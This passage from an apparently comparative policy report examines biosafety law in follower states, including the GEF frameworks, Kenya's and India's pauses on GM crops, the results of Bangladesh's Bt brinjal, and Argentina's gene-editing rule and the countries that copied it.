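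Some critics thought the GEF programme was against the biotechnology industry, and others thought it was against the industry's opponents. The evaluators concluded that UNEP and the other agencies had worked hard to stay neutral and had succeeded. The evaluation team's two leaders came from Agbios, a biotechnology consultancy, and the conservation body IUCN, and the team heard from both an industry coalition and a network of critical NGOs.

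Their finding rests largely on the programme's consistency with the Protocol, which neither promotes nor opposes GM crops, and it is convincing on that point. But the programme favoured one kind of institution, steering experienced and inexperienced states alike towards a new law and an expert committee. In the terms used for data protection, this looks more like emulation than learning. Donors paid for the text of a framework, and few governments had the time or the foreign risk assessments to examine how well the model worked.

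### Laws without crops

Njagi and colleagues name seven countries that have biosafety laws but do not use GM crops: Zambia, Mali, Senegal, Niger, Benin, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. Namibia's law dates from 2006 and Benin's from 2021. A government may reasonably decide that it does not want GM crops, and a law gives it a legal basis for refusing them. McLean and her co-authors would probably count most of these laws as failures because they have not brought farmers any new seed, but that test is too narrow.

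A country can need a biosafety law even if it grows no GM crops. The 2006 evaluators expected many inexperienced countries to use their laws first to decide on food imports, often food aid. Kenya approved 28 imports of GM maize and soybeans for humanitarian purposes in 2011 and 2012, years before any farmer there grew a GM crop commercially. Ten of the 14 African frameworks that the evaluators examined had a simpler procedure for food and feed.

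This kind of preparation is useful only if officials could handle an application when it came. Namibia has some of what it would need, including guidelines for GM food and feed and a requirement that permit holders report on monitoring. Côte d'Ivoire passed its law in 2016 but still lacks the implementing rules, and Niger's 2019 law leaves the type of monitoring to future decrees. Those two laws are closer to having the form of regulation without the function. Even good preparation decays, because trained officials change jobs or emigrate, and those who stay get no practice if no applications arrive.

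The evaluators suggested a shorter law for such countries, covering the provisions they needed most. Governments could also have shared assessors with their neighbours, but by 2006 only countries about to join the EU had harmonised their rules. Small states could still pool expertise this way twenty years later.

Waiting until a GM crop arrives to pass a biosafety law also has drawbacks. Tunisia had a UNEP project to put its biosafety framework into practice from 2006 to 2014, according to UNEP's evaluation, but it still has no biosafety law. It has no GM crops either, so the gap has probably done little harm so far. Egypt had a draft law in 2006, approved a GM maize in 2008 without having passed the law, and suspended cultivation in 2012. The draft is still waiting for cabinet approval.

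## Kenya and India: pauses on genetically modified crops

Kenya and India paused GM crops deliberately, while most other countries with a biosafety law but no GM crops ended up there without deciding to wait. India's environment minister stopped the release of a GM aubergine in 2010, and Kenya's cabinet banned GM crops and GM food imports in 2012. Both countries already had a regulator, and both governments gave reasons for waiting, so the results can be compared with what they promised.

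### Kenya's ban and the study behind it

Kenya's Biosafety Act of 2009 created the National Biosafety Authority, which began full operations in 2010. Anyone who wants to import, test, grow or sell a GM organism must apply to it. The Authority sends the application to other agencies and outside experts, assesses the risks and asks the public for comments. It has 150 days to decide. By 2012 Kenya also had regulations on laboratory work, release into the environment, imports and labelling.

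The ban arose from a single study. In September 2012 a team led by the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported more tumours and earlier deaths in rats that ate a herbicide-tolerant GM maize or drank water containing the herbicide Roundup. Kenya's health minister, Beth Mugo, cited the study to the government, and the cabinet imposed the ban seven weeks after publication. Roy Mugiira, then head of the Biosafety Authority, later told Kenya's Environment and Land Court in an affidavit that the study was the only basis for the ban (*Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others*, 2023).

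The study was too weak to support such a decision. It used only ten rats of each sex on each diet, from a strain that often develops tumours with age, so chance alone could produce large differences between groups. It also tested only one type of maize, while the ban covered every GM crop. The journal retracted the paper as inconclusive little more than a year later, and Séralini's team republished it elsewhere in 2014.

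The cabinet had said the ban would last until experts reviewed the evidence on human health. Mugo appointed a taskforce under Professor Kihumbu Thairu to review that evidence, Kenya's capacity to regulate GM organisms, and other countries' practices, all sensible subjects for a follower state to study. The taskforce delivered its report in 2014, but the government never published it, as Kenya's Court of Appeal noted in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). The ban continued for another eight years.

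Kenya's cabinet lifted the ban on 3 October 2022, during a severe drought, and cited the taskforce's recommendation. Kenya had reviewed the evidence, but the review took about two of the ban's ten years. Nobody outside government can check the taskforce's reasoning or find out why ministers took eight years to act on its recommendation.

### What the Authority built

Research continued during the ban. In June 2015 Kenya's agricultural research organisation and a partner foundation applied to release Bt maize, which resists stem-boring caterpillars. The Authority advertised the application, held a public forum and allowed trials. In 2020 the government let farmers plant Bt cotton, although the ban on open cultivation remained in force. The Authority approved the maize on 12 October 2022, more than seven years after the application and nine days after the ban ended.

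By 2024 Kenya's biosafety regulator had approved more than 50 projects, according to *Genetically modified crops in Africa* (Ipinyomi, Aliyu and colleagues, 2026). Most were confined to laboratories and greenhouses, about 15 were field trials, and three were releases of cotton, maize and a disease-resistant cassava. This gave officials practice in judging applications, which many of the donor-funded biosafety systems elsewhere in Africa never had.

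Testing capacity grew more slowly. The Authority's annual report for 2024–25, published in the *Report of the Auditor-General on National Biosafety Authority*, records tests on 409 samples for GM content, but the laboratory had only just applied for accreditation. A new headquarters with a testing laboratory was still being planned, on about five acres that the government had set aside. The Authority raised its approved posts from 53 to 106 only after the ban ended, because its workload had risen, and it recruited six people that year.

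The Authority's funding has also changed. After it raised its charges, its fee income rose from 17 million shillings to 252 million (about $2 million) in one year, while its government grant fell from 200 million to 129 million. Fees now provide about two-thirds of its income. Relying on fees protects it from budget cuts but makes it dependent on the people whose imports and applications it judges.

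Some basic enforcement was still missing in 2026. That July, the Authority relied on the Act of 2009 to tell customs and plant-health officers to make sure no GM imports were released without its clearance, according to allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026).

### A second pause in the courts

Opponents sued within ten days of the lifting of the ban, and the High Court kept the ban in place while it considered the case. It wanted to hear expert witnesses on the effects of GM crops on health and the environment. The Law Society of Kenya brought a separate case in the Environment and Land Court, which dismissed it in October 2023. The judge, Oscar Angote, found that Kenya's laws and institutions were adequate to assess the safety of GM food, but did not rule on whether it was safe. He added that nobody could plant the maize without a licence from the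 environment agency.

In November 2024 the High Court struck out the remaining petitions because Angote had already decided the same issues. The experts never testified. The Kenya Peasants League appealed, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal barred the government from taking further steps to allow GM imports or carry out the 2022 decision until it had ruled. *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* (Kershen, 2025) describes this as a procedural ruling about whether opponents can bring the same issues to court again. The appeal did concern that question, but the injunction also had immediate practical effects.

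The judges made a version of Collingridge's argument about entrenchment. They said that GM plants reproduce and cross with other varieties, and that once farmers adopt them, they are hard to remove from the food supply. The government did not dispute this. The judges thought it was worth waiting "a couple of months".

The wait has been much longer. In another case, a court in Kisumu halted the commercial release of Bt maize while it considers whether the Biosafety Act is constitutional. In June 2026 the Authority was defending its procedures against a further High Court petition, arguing that the earlier judgment still stood because no appeal had overturned it (Walter, 2026, *Gov't defends Kenya's GMO approval process, says it meets global standards*). Kilimo News reports that the litigation has also delayed the cassava (*NBA Assures GMOs are Optional Amid Court Delays on High-Yielding Cassava*).

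### India's moratorium on Bt brinjal

Brinjal is the Indian name for aubergine. Bt brinjal is poisonous to the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that farmers otherwise fight with frequent spraying. Mahyco, an Indian seed company partly owned by the American company Monsanto, developed the crop and shared the technology with public universities. USAID supported the work.

India had regulated GM organisms since 1989 and had approved Bt cotton in 2002. In October 2009 its regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, cleared Bt brinjal, which would have been India's first GM food crop. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, put the decision on hold and chaired seven public hearings in early 2010. About 8,000 people attended, including farmers, scientists, campaigners and seed dealers. Ramesh declared a moratorium on 9 February.

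Ramesh gave better reasons than Kenya's cabinet did. He wanted independent safety tests because Mahyco had carried out or commissioned most of the existing ones. India is a centre of diversity for brinjal, with more than two thousand varieties, and he worried about how the new gene would affect them. West Bengal, Orissa and Bihar, which together grew more than half the country's brinjal, were among the states whose governments objected or urged caution.

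The moratorium was to last until independent studies had satisfied both the public and professionals that the crop was safe for health and the environment in the long term. Ramesh also wanted India to use the time to set up an independent regulator. But he set no deadline, named no laboratory to do the studies and did not say what result would be good enough. Satisfying the public is also difficult, because a determined minority can always remain unsatisfied.

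### What became of the conditions

The regulator consulted scientists about further tests in 2011, but no agreed programme of independent long-term studies followed. India's six main science academies had recommended a limited release in 2010, but had to withdraw and revise their report after journalists found passages in it copied from an article by a supporter of GM crops. The government had still not declared the conditions met 15 years after the moratorium began.

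India did not create the new regulator either. In 2013 the government introduced a bill for a Biotechnology Regulatory Authority under the science ministry. Critics objected that the ministry would have a conflict of interest because it also funded the development of GM crops. The bill lapsed when Parliament's term ended in 2014, and the old committee, renamed in 2010 from "Approval" to "Appraisal" Committee, stayed in charge.

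India did review its regulatory system. In 2012 a parliamentary committee called for an end to field trials and an inquiry into how Bt brinjal had won clearance. In 2013 an expert panel appointed by the Supreme Court found serious gaps in safety assessment and recommended delaying GM food crops until the government had fixed the gaps, though one member dissented. The government did not build a better regulator, although these reviews could have served as a plan for one.

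Gathering new evidence became harder during the moratorium. From 2011 companies and institutes needed a state government's consent to run a field trial in that state, and many states refused. In 2020 the regulator allowed trials in eight states of a different Bt brinjal, developed by a public research institute, again subject to the states' consent. Despite the moratorium, officials confirmed in 2019 that a farmer in Haryana was growing Bt brinjal illegally.

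### GM mustard

The unresolved questions came up again with GM mustard, which University of Delhi scientists developed with public money. They inserted genes that make high-yielding hybrids easier to breed, and one that gives herbicide tolerance. India imports more than half its cooking oil, so the government had a strong reason to want a better oilseed. The regulator recommended the mustard in 2017, but the environment ministry did not act until October 2022, when it approved release for seed production and further testing.

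One condition of the approval was that researchers study the effects on honeybees within two years of the release. Ramesh had asked twelve years earlier for independent evidence before release, but the regulator was willing to collect some of it afterwards.

Campaigners challenged the approval, and in July 2024 two Supreme Court judges disagreed about it. Justice B.V. Nagarathna would have cancelled it, partly because the regulator had relied on foreign research without Indian studies of the environmental effects. Canada has grown GM canola, a close relative of mustard, since the 1990s, but its insects, weeds and farming practices differ from India's. Justice Sanjay Karol found the process sound. The judges sent the case to a larger bench and told the government to write a national policy on GM crops.

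### Bangladesh and the same crop

Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in October 2013, less than four years after India stopped it. The Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute had put Mahyco's gene into local varieties, with funding from USAID and help from Cornell University. The toxicity and allergy tests came mainly from the file Mahyco had prepared in India, and the institute added several seasons of field trials in Bangladesh.

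The two governments made opposite decisions about largely the same safety data. India's minister thought the company's role made the evidence insufficient, while Bangladesh's regulators accepted the evidence, and a public institute that wanted to release the crop carried out the local work. Vendors and donors clearly shaped the process in Bangladesh, since they supplied the gene, the money and much of the evidence. However, farmers got open-pollinated varieties, whose seed they can save and replant, so they did not have to buy hybrid seed from Mahyco every year.

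Twenty farmers planted the crop in 2014, and some lost plants to bacterial wilt, a disease the inserted gene does not affect. More than 27,000 farmers were growing it by 2018. The best evidence on how it performed comes from a randomised trial by Akhter Ahmed and colleagues, most of them at the International Food Policy Research Institute. They assigned 100 villages to grow a Bt variety and 100 to grow the same variety without the gene. About 1,200 farmers took part, and both groups received training. Anthony Shelton of Cornell and colleagues later surveyed farmers who had chosen their own variety.

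| | Randomised trial, 2017–18 | Farmer survey, published 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | About 1,200 farmers in 200 villages | 195 Bt growers and 196 others |
| Yield | 51% higher | 19.6% higher |
| Money | Net revenue 128% higher | Revenue 21.7% higher |
| Pesticides and health | Toxicity of pesticides used fell by up to 76% | Not comparable |

The trial is stronger evidence because it assigned the Bt variety at random, so better farmers could not choose it and make it look more productive. The survey may have found a smaller effect because varieties, pests and growing conditions differed, so the 51% gain may not apply to every farmer. Farmers in the trial who already had symptoms consistent with pesticide poisoning were less likely to report them after growing the Bt crop. USAID funded both studies, and Shelton led the project that promoted the crop.

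These results are good evidence on the farming question but cover only part of Ramesh's, because a one-season trial cannot detect slow effects on consumers or wild plants. The trial does show that delay itself harmed health, because farmers without the Bt crop kept spraying more toxic pesticides.

### Estimates of the cost of delay

For India, Vijesh Krishna and Matin Qaim estimated in 2008 that Bt brinjal hybrids could bring farmers, consumers and the seed company about $108 million a year. They relied partly on Mahyco's field trials, which may have been better managed than ordinary farms. The Bangladeshi trial supports their conclusion that Bt brinjal would bring gains, but it cannot confirm the amount.

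The most detailed Kenyan estimate comes from Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*. They assume that adoption of GM maize would reach 40% after 20 years. They count the gain to farmers and consumers from a larger harvest, and the reduction in stunting, in which poor nutrition or health keeps children from growing to a normal height. They value each case of stunting at $1,000.

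| Cost of delaying GM maize in Kenya, million dollars | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers and consumers | 19 | 157 |
| Stunting | 3–31 | 27–262 |
| Total | 22–50 | 184–419 |

A ten-year delay costs about eight times as much as a one-year delay because the model postpones the whole stream of benefits and discounts later years by 4%:

cost of delay = total benefit × (1 − e^(−0.04 × years))

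At the high end, the total benefit is about $1.27 billion. A one-year delay reduces it by 3.9%, or $50 million, and a ten-year delay by 33%, or $419 million.

The wide range comes entirely from the two estimates for stunting, which differ almost tenfold because they use different assumptions about how far extra maize would improve children's nutrition. Wesseler and colleagues also calculate that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting the maize in 2006, a date taken from the schedule of the project developing it. The ban accounts for only part of the loss, because it came six years after that date and three years after the Biosafety Act.

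The maize's benefits might also have shrunk if Kenyan insects had become resistant to it. Ipinyomi and colleagues report that insects in South Africa became resistant to MON 810, the type of Bt maize that Kenya later approved, and that another type replaced it from 2010. A follower state could learn from this, for example by requiring farmers to plant some ordinary maize nearby, which slows resistance.

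The same model partly supports waiting, because releasing a GM crop is hard to reverse. Wesseler and colleagues find that expected wider costs of only about 68 cents per dollar of benefit are enough to justify a delay. But this assumes that the delay produces information. Kenya had its taskforce's report after two years, and India never commissioned the studies it had asked for, so the argument covers only a small part of either pause.

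Drought made the drawbacks of Kenya's import restrictions more visible in 2026. In allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026), the South African agricultural economist Wandile Sihlobo wrote that Kenya might need to import two million tonnes of maize, half its annual requirement. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries grow in large amounts. South Africa had more than three million tonnes to export, but most of its maize is GM. Sihlobo works for a South African agribusiness association whose members would gain from the trade, but the shortage is not in doubt.

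### Public choice and seed diversity

Supporters of the pauses have raised concerns beyond food safety. The Law Society of Kenya argued that small farms lie close together and that farmers save and exchange seed, so nobody could remove GM maize after it had spread. It also feared that companies could sue farmers whose fields had picked up patented genes, and that exporters of crops such as baby corn would have to pay for tests to show that their produce was not GM. Greenpeace Africa welcomed the 2025 injunction as a chance to reconsider Kenya's agricultural policy.

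Governments can address some of these concerns by requiring distances between fields, deciding who pays for contamination, and keeping seed banks of local varieties. Kenya had ten years to write such rules, but in 2023 the Law Society told the court that the country still had none on keeping GM maize apart from other maize or on compensating farmers. The Authority replied that different farming systems already coexisted.

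Experience elsewhere also supports some caution. Burkina Faso adopted Bt cotton early, then abandoned it because the fibres were shorter and sold for less, even though farmers liked the yields. The Philippines approved Bt brinjal for commercial growing in 2022, but in 2024 the Court of Appeals ordered the government to revoke the permits. Kershen reports that the court found regulators had no working system for monitoring the crop after release. An appeal to the Supreme Court followed.

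India has a stronger claim than Kenya to have protected public choice. Ramesh travelled to the hearings, published his reasons and listened to the states that the crop would have affected. Kenya's Environment and Land Court pointed out that the cabinet consulted nobody before imposing its ban. But even in India, the public could only choose to stop the crop, because the government never produced the independent studies or the new regulator that might have let people choose it with more confidence.

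Neither pause did much by itself to protect seed diversity. In Kenya, ordinary seed law was a more direct threat to farmers who exchanged local varieties. They faced fines of up to a million shillings and two years in prison for selling or exchanging unregistered seed, according to Farmer's Weekly's *Kenyan farmers granted reprieve in seed-saving dispute*. After 15 smallholders sued, the High Court removed the criminal penalties in November 2025. The plant-health inspectorate appealed the ruling.

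## Argentina: the first rule for gene-edited crops

Kenya and India paused crops that other countries were already growing. Argentina acted much earlier, when hardly any farmer in the world was growing a gene-edited plant. In May 2015 it became the first country to set out how regulators should decide whether such a plant counts as genetically modified. Argentina was a follower in the technology, since laboratories in the United States and Europe had done most of the work on gene editing, but at least ten countries have since adopted criteria similar to its own.

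### Why gene editing strained the old definitions

Older genetic engineering adds genes to a plant, whereas gene editing can change the DNA the plant already has. An enzyme called a site-directed nuclease (SDN) cuts the DNA at a chosen place, and the cell repairs the cut. Regulators often sort edits into three types. In SDN-1, the cell repairs the cut without a template and usually loses or gains a few letters of DNA, which can switch a gene off. In SDN-2, scientists supply a short template, and the cell copies a small planned change from it. In SDN-3, they supply a longer sequence, often a whole gene, which becomes part of the plant's DNA.

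CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, dates from 2012 and made editing cheap. Anyone can buy a kit online for less than $200, according to *El marco normativo como fomento a la I+D+i científico-tecnológica en Argentina* (Bilañski, 2023), a critical study of Argentine policy.

Most countries base their definition of a GM organism on the Cartagena Protocol, which requires both a novel combination of genetic material and the use of modern biotechnology. Every gene-edited plant involves modern biotechnology, but whether each has a novel combination of genetic material is debatable. A plant that has lost five DNA bases from one of its own genes contains no DNA from another organism, and breeders have long caused similar losses with radiation and chemicals.

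The answer matters to developers because it affects the cost and time needed to bring an edited crop to market. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* (Entine, Felipe and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which plant breeders and regulatory experts estimated these at $24.5 million and 14 years under GM rules, and $10.5 million and 5 years under the rules for conventional varieties.

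### Three years of preparation

Argentina had long experience with genetic modification, the older technology. In 1991 people in the farm sector asked the government to let them experiment with GM plants. The government promptly created the National Advisory Commission on Agricultural Biotechnology (CONABIA), according to *Experiences, learnings and perspectives in the regulation of agricultural biotechnology* (Lewi, Godoy and Simeone, 2025). Its experts in agriculture, health and the environment advise the agriculture ministry on applications. In 1996 Argentina became one of the first six countries to grow GM crops commercially.

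In 2012 Argentina's regulators noticed that new breeding techniques, which include gene editing, were appearing more often in scientific journals. They also read an influential report on these techniques from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They wanted criteria in place before the first products reached them.

According to Entine and colleagues, who include the Argentine regulator Martín Lema, the regulators then tested examples from the scientific literature against the existing definition of a GM organism and concluded that many of the products fell outside it. They next looked at how the GM rules fitted with the separate rules for registering new conventional varieties, since an edited crop might have to go through both. The last problem was timing, because developers wanted an early answer but regulators needed data on the finished plant.

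CONABIA reviewed the state of the techniques worldwide in 2013. Foreign regulators offered precedents but no general test. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, had been answering letters since about 2010 from developers who asked whether a particular plant needed its approval. Argentina's agriculture secretariat issued its rule, Resolution 173, on 12 May 2015. The trade magazine Seed World describes it as the outcome of a three-year debate that took account of discussions overseas.

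This is good evidence that the regulators studied foreign work, though that work consisted of reports and individual rulings. They could not examine how edited crops had performed under any country's rules, because there were almost no such crops.

Argentina did have results from its own GM rules. Bilañski cites an estimate that a new GM seed takes eight to ten years and $100 million to develop, with most of the money spent in the final stage, when the developer has to satisfy regulators. Few Argentine institutions could afford this. Of the 493 GM products approved worldwide by 2017, only 29 came from developing countries. Argentina had also followed a "mirror policy", approving only GM seeds that Europe had already approved, to protect its exports. The 2015 rule therefore addressed a known fault in the GM rules, which was their cost to local developers. Nobody had found that those rules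 were failing to protect people or the environment.

### How the procedure works

A developer starts with a prior consultation, a form that describes the intended change and the planned method. The plant need not exist yet. CONABIA then asks only whether the plant has a new combination of genetic material, which Argentina defines as the stable, joint insertion of one or more genes or DNA sequences that form part of a defined genetic construct. The rule does not list techniques, so it does not go out of date when someone invents a new one.

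Under the 2015 rule, CONABIA had 60 days to reply, as Lewi and Vicién (2020) explain in *Argentina's Local Crop Biotechnology Developments*. If the plant did not exist yet, the reply was provisional, and the developer had to submit a second form once it did. CONABIA then checked that the changes matched the ones it had assessed.

A potato that browns less shows how this works. Researchers at INTA, Argentina's public agricultural research institute, used CRISPR to alter a gene for polyphenol oxidase, an enzyme that turns cut potatoes brown. Goberna, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Editing*, cite it as an example of a local edited product. The INTA team put the DNA-cutting enzyme and its guide molecule into the cells ready-made. A common alternative is to insert genes for these tools and breed those genes out later, which is difficult in potatoes because crossing a variety mixes up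 its other traits.

At the design stage, such a team would tell CONABIA which gene it meant to disable and that it planned to leave no added DNA in the potato. CONABIA would reply that the potato would not be a GM organism. Once the team had grown the potato, it would submit molecular evidence of what had changed, and the outcome would depend on that evidence.

| Finished potato | New combination? | Next step |
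|---|---|---|
| Browning gene altered, no added DNA | No | Register it as a conventional variety |
| Browning gene altered, but part of an inserted construct remains | Probably yes | Go through GM approval, or select a line without the insert |
| Gene from another species added | Yes | Go through GM approval |

GM approval involves three reviews. CONABIA assesses risks to the farm environment, the food safety agency SENASA assesses risks to people and animals that eat the crop, and a market directorate assesses the effect on trade. A potato in the first row needs none of these reviews.

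Argentina took its definition from a treaty it had signed but not ratified. Of the adopters listed in *Regulatory landscape for new breeding techniques (NBTs)* (Fernández Ríos, Benítez Candia and colleagues, 2024), only Argentina and Chile are outside the treaty. Using the treaty's words probably helped the rule spread, because member countries could adopt Argentina's reading without changing their own definitions.

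### What developers submitted

In *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*, Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020) compared the GM products that Argentina had approved with the products of new techniques that it had ruled were not GM. Most of the second group were gene-edited.

| | Approved GM products | New-technique products ruled not GM |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 23 years | 3 years |
| Developers | Multinationals only for the first two decades | About half from research institutes and small Argentine firms, most of the rest from small foreign firms |
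| Largest developer's share | 40% of GM crops | 23%, a public research institute |
| Organisms | Mostly soybeans, maize and cotton | A wider range of crops, plus animals and microbes |
| Traits | Mostly herbicide tolerance and insect resistance | More varied, including heat tolerance and resistance to a fungus |

More developers had submitted products made with new techniques in three years than had won approval for GM products in 23 years. Whelan and colleagues conclude that gene-edited products move from laboratory to market much faster than GM products, and that the rule is already stimulating local innovation.

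The data don't fully support the first conclusion. It depends on treating a ruling that a product is not GM as equivalent to a GM approval, since either leaves the developer one step from the market. But Goberna and colleagues counted 35 consultations from 2015 to 2021, and 60% were about hypothetical products that had not been developed yet. An approved GM crop is finished and tested, so the comparison makes gene editing look faster than it is.

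The study also cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of CRISPR. Editing is much cheaper than older genetic engineering, so small laboratories might have adopted it even under stricter rules, although fewer would probably have tried to sell the results. A comparison with a country that had similar laboratories but kept edited plants under GM rules would help. Whelan and Lema had both worked for the ministry's biotechnology directorate, which helps run the procedure. They call their findings preliminary.

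In the longer count by Goberna and colleagues, who also work for the ministry, Argentine developers still accounted for most of the consultations (66%), compared with 5% of GM products. Public institutions submitted 31% of the consultations and private companies 60%. The number then grew quickly, and by November 2024 CONABIA had received 92 consultations about finished plants and 32 about plants at an early stage, according to *The Global Advance of Genome-Edited Plants to the Market*. About three-quarters of these consultations therefore concerned plants that already existed, though a consultation does not show that anyone is growing or selling the crop.

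### Changes to the rule

The government extended the procedure to animals and microorganisms in 2019. Resolution 21, issued in February 2021, put crops, animals and microorganisms under a single rule, separate from the GM regulations. It also gave CONABIA 80 working days, or nearly four months, to reply.

In March 2026, Argentina's Secretariat of Agriculture, Livestock and Fisheries replaced that version with *Resolution No. 24/2026*. Goberna explains in *Argentina's Updated Approach to New Breeding Techniques* that developers no longer have to join the register of GM operators before they consult, which helps small developers, and that they can now submit several plant lines in one application.

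The test became more detailed. A plant with an insertion now counts as GM only if neither conventional breeding nor nature could have produced the same genotype, and if the plant makes something new to its species' gene pool. Under this wording, a cultivated potato with a gene from a wild potato might count as conventional. Lewi and colleagues report that CONABIA already considered whether breeders or nature could have produced a change, so the revision may partly codify existing practice.

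### How the model spread

Fernández Ríos and colleagues list ten countries that have adopted Argentina's criteria. The table's last column also draws on Entine and colleagues, who date Chile's procedure to 2016.

| Country | First rule | In the Cartagena Protocol | Likeness to Argentina's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2017 | No | Text strongly resembles it |
| Brazil | 2018 | Yes | Different text, same results on concrete examples |
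| Colombia | 2018 | Yes | Text strongly resembles it |
| Paraguay, Guatemala, Honduras | 2019 | Yes | Less detailed, same direction |
| Ecuador | 2019 | Yes | Only organisms with recombinant or foreign DNA count as GM |
| Philippines, Nigeria | 2020 | Yes | Similar criteria |
| Kenya | 2022 | Yes | Similar criteria |

Brazil did the most work of its own. Its biosafety commission set up a group of experts in 2014, before Argentina issued its rule, and they studied the techniques for three years. All 27 members of the commission approved the resulting resolution in January 2018. The resolution draws on other countries' experience, but it lists grounds for treating a product as conventional, such as mutations that radiation could also have caused. By September 2020 the commission had received 23 consultations and ruled that every crop among them was conventional.

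Chile and Colombia look closer to emulation. They followed Argentina's text within about three years, when CONABIA had decided only a few cases and no edited crop had a long record in the field. But they were copying a procedure, and a few years of decisions can show whether one is workable. Entine and colleagues attribute the early adoptions to domestic causes: mature regulatory systems and local projects that needed a predictable path.

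Argentina also promoted its approach. In 2023 it helped found a group of regulators from Latin America, Africa and Asia, which met in Buenos Aires and then in Nairobi. At the second meeting, the Argentine delegation trained officials from 19 countries on hypothetical edited products. Kenya, the co-host, had issued its guidelines the year before, so the training could not have led to them. Argentine regulators helped write most of the accounts of Argentina's influence, including the table of adopters by Fernández Ríos and colleagues, so the evidence comes largely from people with a stake in it.

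Newer rules take the same approach. Panama's procedure, published in July 2026, tests for a novel combination of genetic material and lets the country recognise decisions by foreign regulators, according to Morrison Foerster's *Plant Gene-Editing Regulation Roundup*. Recognising those decisions could save a small state much of the cost of employing its own experts. Peru still has a moratorium on GM organisms, but its new guidelines could let farmers grow edited plants that contain no foreign genetic material.

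### The European Union's 2026 rules

In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that organisms made with the new editing techniques fall under GM law. Scientists and companies pressed for a change, and the European Parliament adopted new rules on 17 June 2026, according to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* (2026). The regulation has been in force since July.

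The law covers "new genomic techniques", which are targeted changes to a plant's own DNA and the insertion of genes from plants it could cross with. Plants go into category 1 if they have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once authorities verify this, they treat the plants much like conventional ones. Plants with more complex changes go into category 2 and stay under GM law.

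The EU's category 1 resembles Argentina's approach in judging the finished plant by what ordinary breeding could have achieved, but the EU is stricter in several ways. It limits the number of changes, whereas Argentina's test is based on insertions. The political deal behind the EU law also kept herbicide-tolerant plants out of category 1, while Whelan and colleagues found that herbicide tolerance was common among the edited products Argentina treats as conventional. The EU also plans a public database of category 1 plants, while Argentina keeps its consultations confidential.

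### Does the rule weaken oversight?

Environmental groups, including GRAIN and the Argentine foundation FARN, object that the rule deregulates crops by changing what counts as GM and that officials evaluate the crops in private. The Genetic Literacy Project, which favours biotechnology, records these criticisms in its tracker of gene-editing rules.

The procedure removes a layer of safety review. Fernández Ríos and colleagues write that Paraguay's version "is not a risk assessment", and neither is Argentina's. CONABIA decides which set of rules applies to a plant. If it classifies the plant as conventional, nobody has to study its effects on insects, wild relatives or people's health as GM law would otherwise require.

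Lema defends the framework as "simple but solid" because it is based on the product instead of the breeding method. Regulators argue that an edited plant with no new combination of genetic material is no riskier than a conventional one, which doesn't go through GM review. Whelan and colleagues say that safety is not negotiable, but that the government should choose the rule that favours innovation when two rules are equally safe. Every edited product must still go through CONABIA, or it counts as GM. The United States has been more permissive since 2020, because breeders there can decide for themselves that a plant qualifies for an exemption.

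The regulators are persuasive about small edits that nature or radiation could have produced, but less so about the resulting traits. In discussing Canada, Entine and colleagues state that whether a plant contains foreign DNA has no bearing on whether it poses a new hazard. If so, the absence of foreign DNA cannot show that a plant is safe. Canada reviews any plant with a sufficiently novel trait, however the breeder produced it, and has applied this rule to a herbicide-tolerant wheat made by ordinary mutation. That approach fits the product-based principle better than Argentina's does, but it discourages some breeding. In one survey, a third of Canadian plant breeders had dropped projects because the result would have needed review.

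The complaint about secrecy has become stronger. Article 4 of the 2026 resolution makes the submission, evaluation and conclusion of every consultation confidential. Goberna writes that the new framework "enhances transparency" by defining its criteria and listing information that developers cannot keep secret. These changes help applicants predict a ruling, but under Article 4 the public has no right to see how CONABIA applied the criteria to a particular plant.

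Critics are also right that the rule serves exporters and developers, whom the government openly wants to help. Argentina is the world's largest exporter of soybean oil and meal, according to the *Meeting report of the OECD conference on "Genome Editing"* (2019). In 2018 it joined five neighbours in a declaration against "unscientific barriers to trade" in edited farm products. Serving exporters doesn't make the rule unsound, but an exporting state has a reason to prefer a definition that makes its products look ordinary to buyers.

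Foreign buyers do not have to accept that definition. Bilañski describes an Argentine company that announced it had edited horse embryos. Polo associations objected, and other countries asked the agriculture ministry whether Argentina had GM horses. CONABIA had the company declare under oath that it had not transferred any embryo to a mare, and the company put the project on hold. An edited crop could run into similar trouble abroad, and it would not have gone through the trade review that a GM crop has to pass. The EU's new rules reduce that risk for plants that qualify for category 1.

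### Experience, motive and legal flexibility

Delay explains little about Argentina's 2015 rule. The country had no deliberation window, because the leading countries did not have results yet. It did have 24 years of experience assessing GM crops, and officials who could read a technical report and understand what it meant for Argentine law. This fits the earlier finding that countries with experience made better use of donor support for biosafety.

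Experience alone does not explain why Argentina acted first. The EU and the United States had regulated GM crops for at least as long, yet the US agriculture department adopted general exemptions for edited plants only in 2020, and the EU changed its law in 2026. Argentina had a stronger motive. It had adopted GM crops early but bought most of the technology from foreign companies, and officials saw editing as a chance for local laboratories to compete. Bilañski also points out that Argentina governs biotechnology mainly through ministerial resolutions and decrees, which do not need a vote in Congress. This let regulators act quickly and avoid the kind of public argument that slowed the EU.

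The countries that came later had more to gain from waiting. Panama could draw on eleven years of Argentine practice and on the rules of at least ten other states. It could have learned how many products CONABIA had received, who had developed them and how often CONABIA had classified a plant as GM. It would have been harder to learn whether the edited plants caused any harm, because a plant treated as conventional gets no special monitoring. Argentina's confidentiality rule will make it even harder for the next follower to learn from Argentina, because the rule covers the conclusions that another regulator would most want to read.

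## Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Germany: AI safety institutes after Britain's

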